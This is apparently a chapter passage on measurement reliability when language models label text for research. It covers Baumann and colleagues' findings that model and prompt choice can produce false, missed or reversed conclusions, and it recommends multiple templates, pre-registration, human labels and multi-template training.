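In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt changes the result when researchers use labels to compare groups, such as the manifestos of two parties. The study covered 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including stance, hate speech, political ideology and humour, with 2 to 48 labels per task. Each task had five to seven prompts, 199 in all. Most came from earlier studies or annotation guidelines, and 72 were paraphrases that OpenAI's o3 model wrote and the team checked. Eighteen models, from 1 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, produced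 13 million labels.

The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in group A than in group B". About half of the groupings used real information about the texts, such as the author's party or gender. The rest split the texts by keyword, by length or at random. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with a model's labels, then checked whether the results agreed at the 5% significance level.

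A false finding is a difference that appears only in the model's labels, a missed effect is one that appears only in the human labels, and a reversed effect is one that appears in both but in opposite directions. The overall error rate is half the sum of the three rates, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference.

| Labels from | False findings | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall error rate |
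|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The larger models missed fewer real effects than the smallest one but produced about as many false findings. Accurate labels didn't guarantee a correct conclusion either, since some runs on one task had an F1 of 93% and still gave the wrong conclusion half the time. Errors were counted by taking the human result as the truth, although some of those results were barely significant. Error rates were highest near the 5% significance threshold, where the rate of false findings came close to 70%.

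Baumann and colleagues also asked whether someone who wanted a particular result could get it by picking the right model and prompt.

| Choices allowed | False finding possible | Real effect can be hidden | Effect can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, any prompt | 94.4% | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| Any of the seven best models | 69.7% | 68.1% | 19.9% |
| One of the seven, two prompts must agree | 59.0% | 61.4% | 13.3% |
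| Two of the seven must agree on one prompt | 61.1% | 62.1% | 14.5% |

Requiring a second prompt or a second model to agree helped only a little. But these figures come from a deliberate search, not ordinary practice. Eighteen models with five prompts each give 90 attempts. Even if each attempt independently had only a 5% chance of a false finding, there would be at least one false finding 99% of the time.

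The effect of the prompt alone is harder to isolate. For the same model, the best and worst prompts differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average. Yet in a regression that predicted wrong conclusions, the presence of examples accounted for 0.1% of the explained variance and prompt length for 0.01%. Baumann and colleagues take this to mean that careful prompting offers little protection. But these small percentages don't show that wording is harmless, because the regression left out the wording itself and included F1, which already reflects much of what a better prompt does.

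### Unusable answers

Invalid answers were spread unevenly in the same experiment. The table gives the share of answers that the parser could not match to a label, averaged over the prompts.

| Task | Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in an online comment | 26 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Main issue in a survey answer | 48 | 6.2% | 19.1% | 1.3% | 0% |
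| Economic ideology in a manifesto | 2 | 2.2% | 3.8% | 14.8% | 8.2% |
| Ideology of a politician's tweet | 2 | 5.5% | 13.1% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Relevance of a tweet | 2 | 34.1% | 28.6% | 14.4% | 28.6% |

Long label lists did not cause most of the failures. GPT-4o had no failures with lists of 26 emotions or 48 issues, but more than a quarter of its answers failed when it only had to decide whether a tweet was relevant.

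The task in the last row had seven prompts, and 28.6% is two sevenths. Eleven of the 18 models had a failure rate within 0.1 percentage points of that figure, and five others were just as close to one seventh. Most likely, one or two prompts failed on nearly every tweet while the others worked, perhaps because the parser did not expect the form of answer the failing prompts produced. An average over the templates hides this, and a researcher who used only one of those prompts might blame the model.

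Baumann and colleagues then excluded every combination of model, task and prompt with more than 1% unusable answers. The error rates of 31% to 50% therefore come only from runs with at least 99% usable answers.

For example, suppose the bank wants to know whether customers who use its app complain about late cards more often than customers who visit a branch, and it classifies 1,000 messages from each group. With one template, 240 of the app messages and 200 of the branch messages are labeled card_late, a significant difference with a p-value of about 0.03. A second template gives the same labels except that 20 of the app messages move to card_lost, so the counts are 220 and 200 and the p-value is about 0.27. Only 1% of the labels changed and all of them are valid, but the bank no longer finds a significant difference.

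### When the gap is smaller than the spread

Suppose the bank is choosing between worked examples and a reasoning request. It writes six templates, makes two versions of each, one with each remedy, and runs all twelve prompts on the same 1,000 labelled messages.

| Accuracy (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning request | 78 | 84 | 81 | 75 | 83 | 79 | 80 |
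| Worked examples | 80 | 85 | 82 | 78 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Accuracy is two points higher on average with examples than with reasoning, but it varies by nine points across the templates with reasoning and by seven across those with examples. If the bank had tested only one template for each remedy, not necessarily the same one, it could have chosen from 36 pairings. Reasoning would have scored higher in 10 of them and tied in three. With template 2 for reasoning and template 4 for examples, the bank would have concluded that reasoning was six points better.

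Both remedies use the same six templates, so the bank can compare them within each template. Examples did better on all six, and the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is about 0.7 to 3.3 points. If the two rows had come from unrelated templates, the interval would have run from about −2 to +6 points, and the bank could not have said which remedy was better. The result supports examples for this model, these messages and templates like these six, but it is weak evidence about other models.

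The bank also learns that its choice of template matters more than its choice of remedy. Moving from template 4 to template 2 gains seven to nine points, while switching to examples gains two. The best combination's score of 85% is probably a little too high, because the bank picked it as the highest of twelve scores. The bank should measure that prompt again on new messages.

Many published comparisons report effects smaller than the differences that can arise between prompts. *The Format Tax*, for instance, found that requesting a format lowered performance by 3.9 points on average, well below the 10-point gap between the best and worst prompts in Baumann and colleagues' tasks. The smaller effect may still be real, since Lee and colleagues averaged over several versions of the prompt, but a difference of that size from a single pair of prompts is weak evidence.

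### Reporting and reducing the sensitivity

The cheapest improvement is to run several templates for each condition and publish all the results. Baumann and colleagues paid about $520 to have GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini label 145,277 texts with several prompts each and rate their confidence. The researchers recommend choosing the models and prompts before the analysis, registering the choice publicly, and reporting every combination tested. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* similarly treats the prompt as a measuring instrument that needs testing, and the labels it produces as a range of results instead of one fixed answer.

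Testing more templates shows how much a result varies between them, but the bank needs messages labelled by people to find out which template is most accurate. With 200 labelled messages and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way. That is precise enough to reject a template that fails badly, but usually not to choose between two good ones.

Human labels help even more when the aim is to compare groups. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, 100 human labels alone produced false findings about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% for a model's labels, whether alone or mixed with a few human ones. Statistical corrections that combine both kinds of label can reduce false findings to about 5%, but they raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower on average than with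 any method that used a model. Choosing the most accurate of the 18 models on a labelled sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, lowered the error rate by only about 4 percentage points.

An organisation that trains its own model can also make it less sensitive to the choice of prompt template. Meng and colleagues turned each training example into several prompts with different wording and layout, then trained the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small set of additional ones. The resulting models performed consistently across templates and had higher F1 scores than models trained on a single template. With a third of the training data, they did about as well as single-template models trained on all of it.

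Ordinary training on one template did not remove the problem, even when Meng and colleagues updated all of the model's weights. A bank that trains a model on its own messages should therefore vary the template during training, even if it plans to use only one afterwards.
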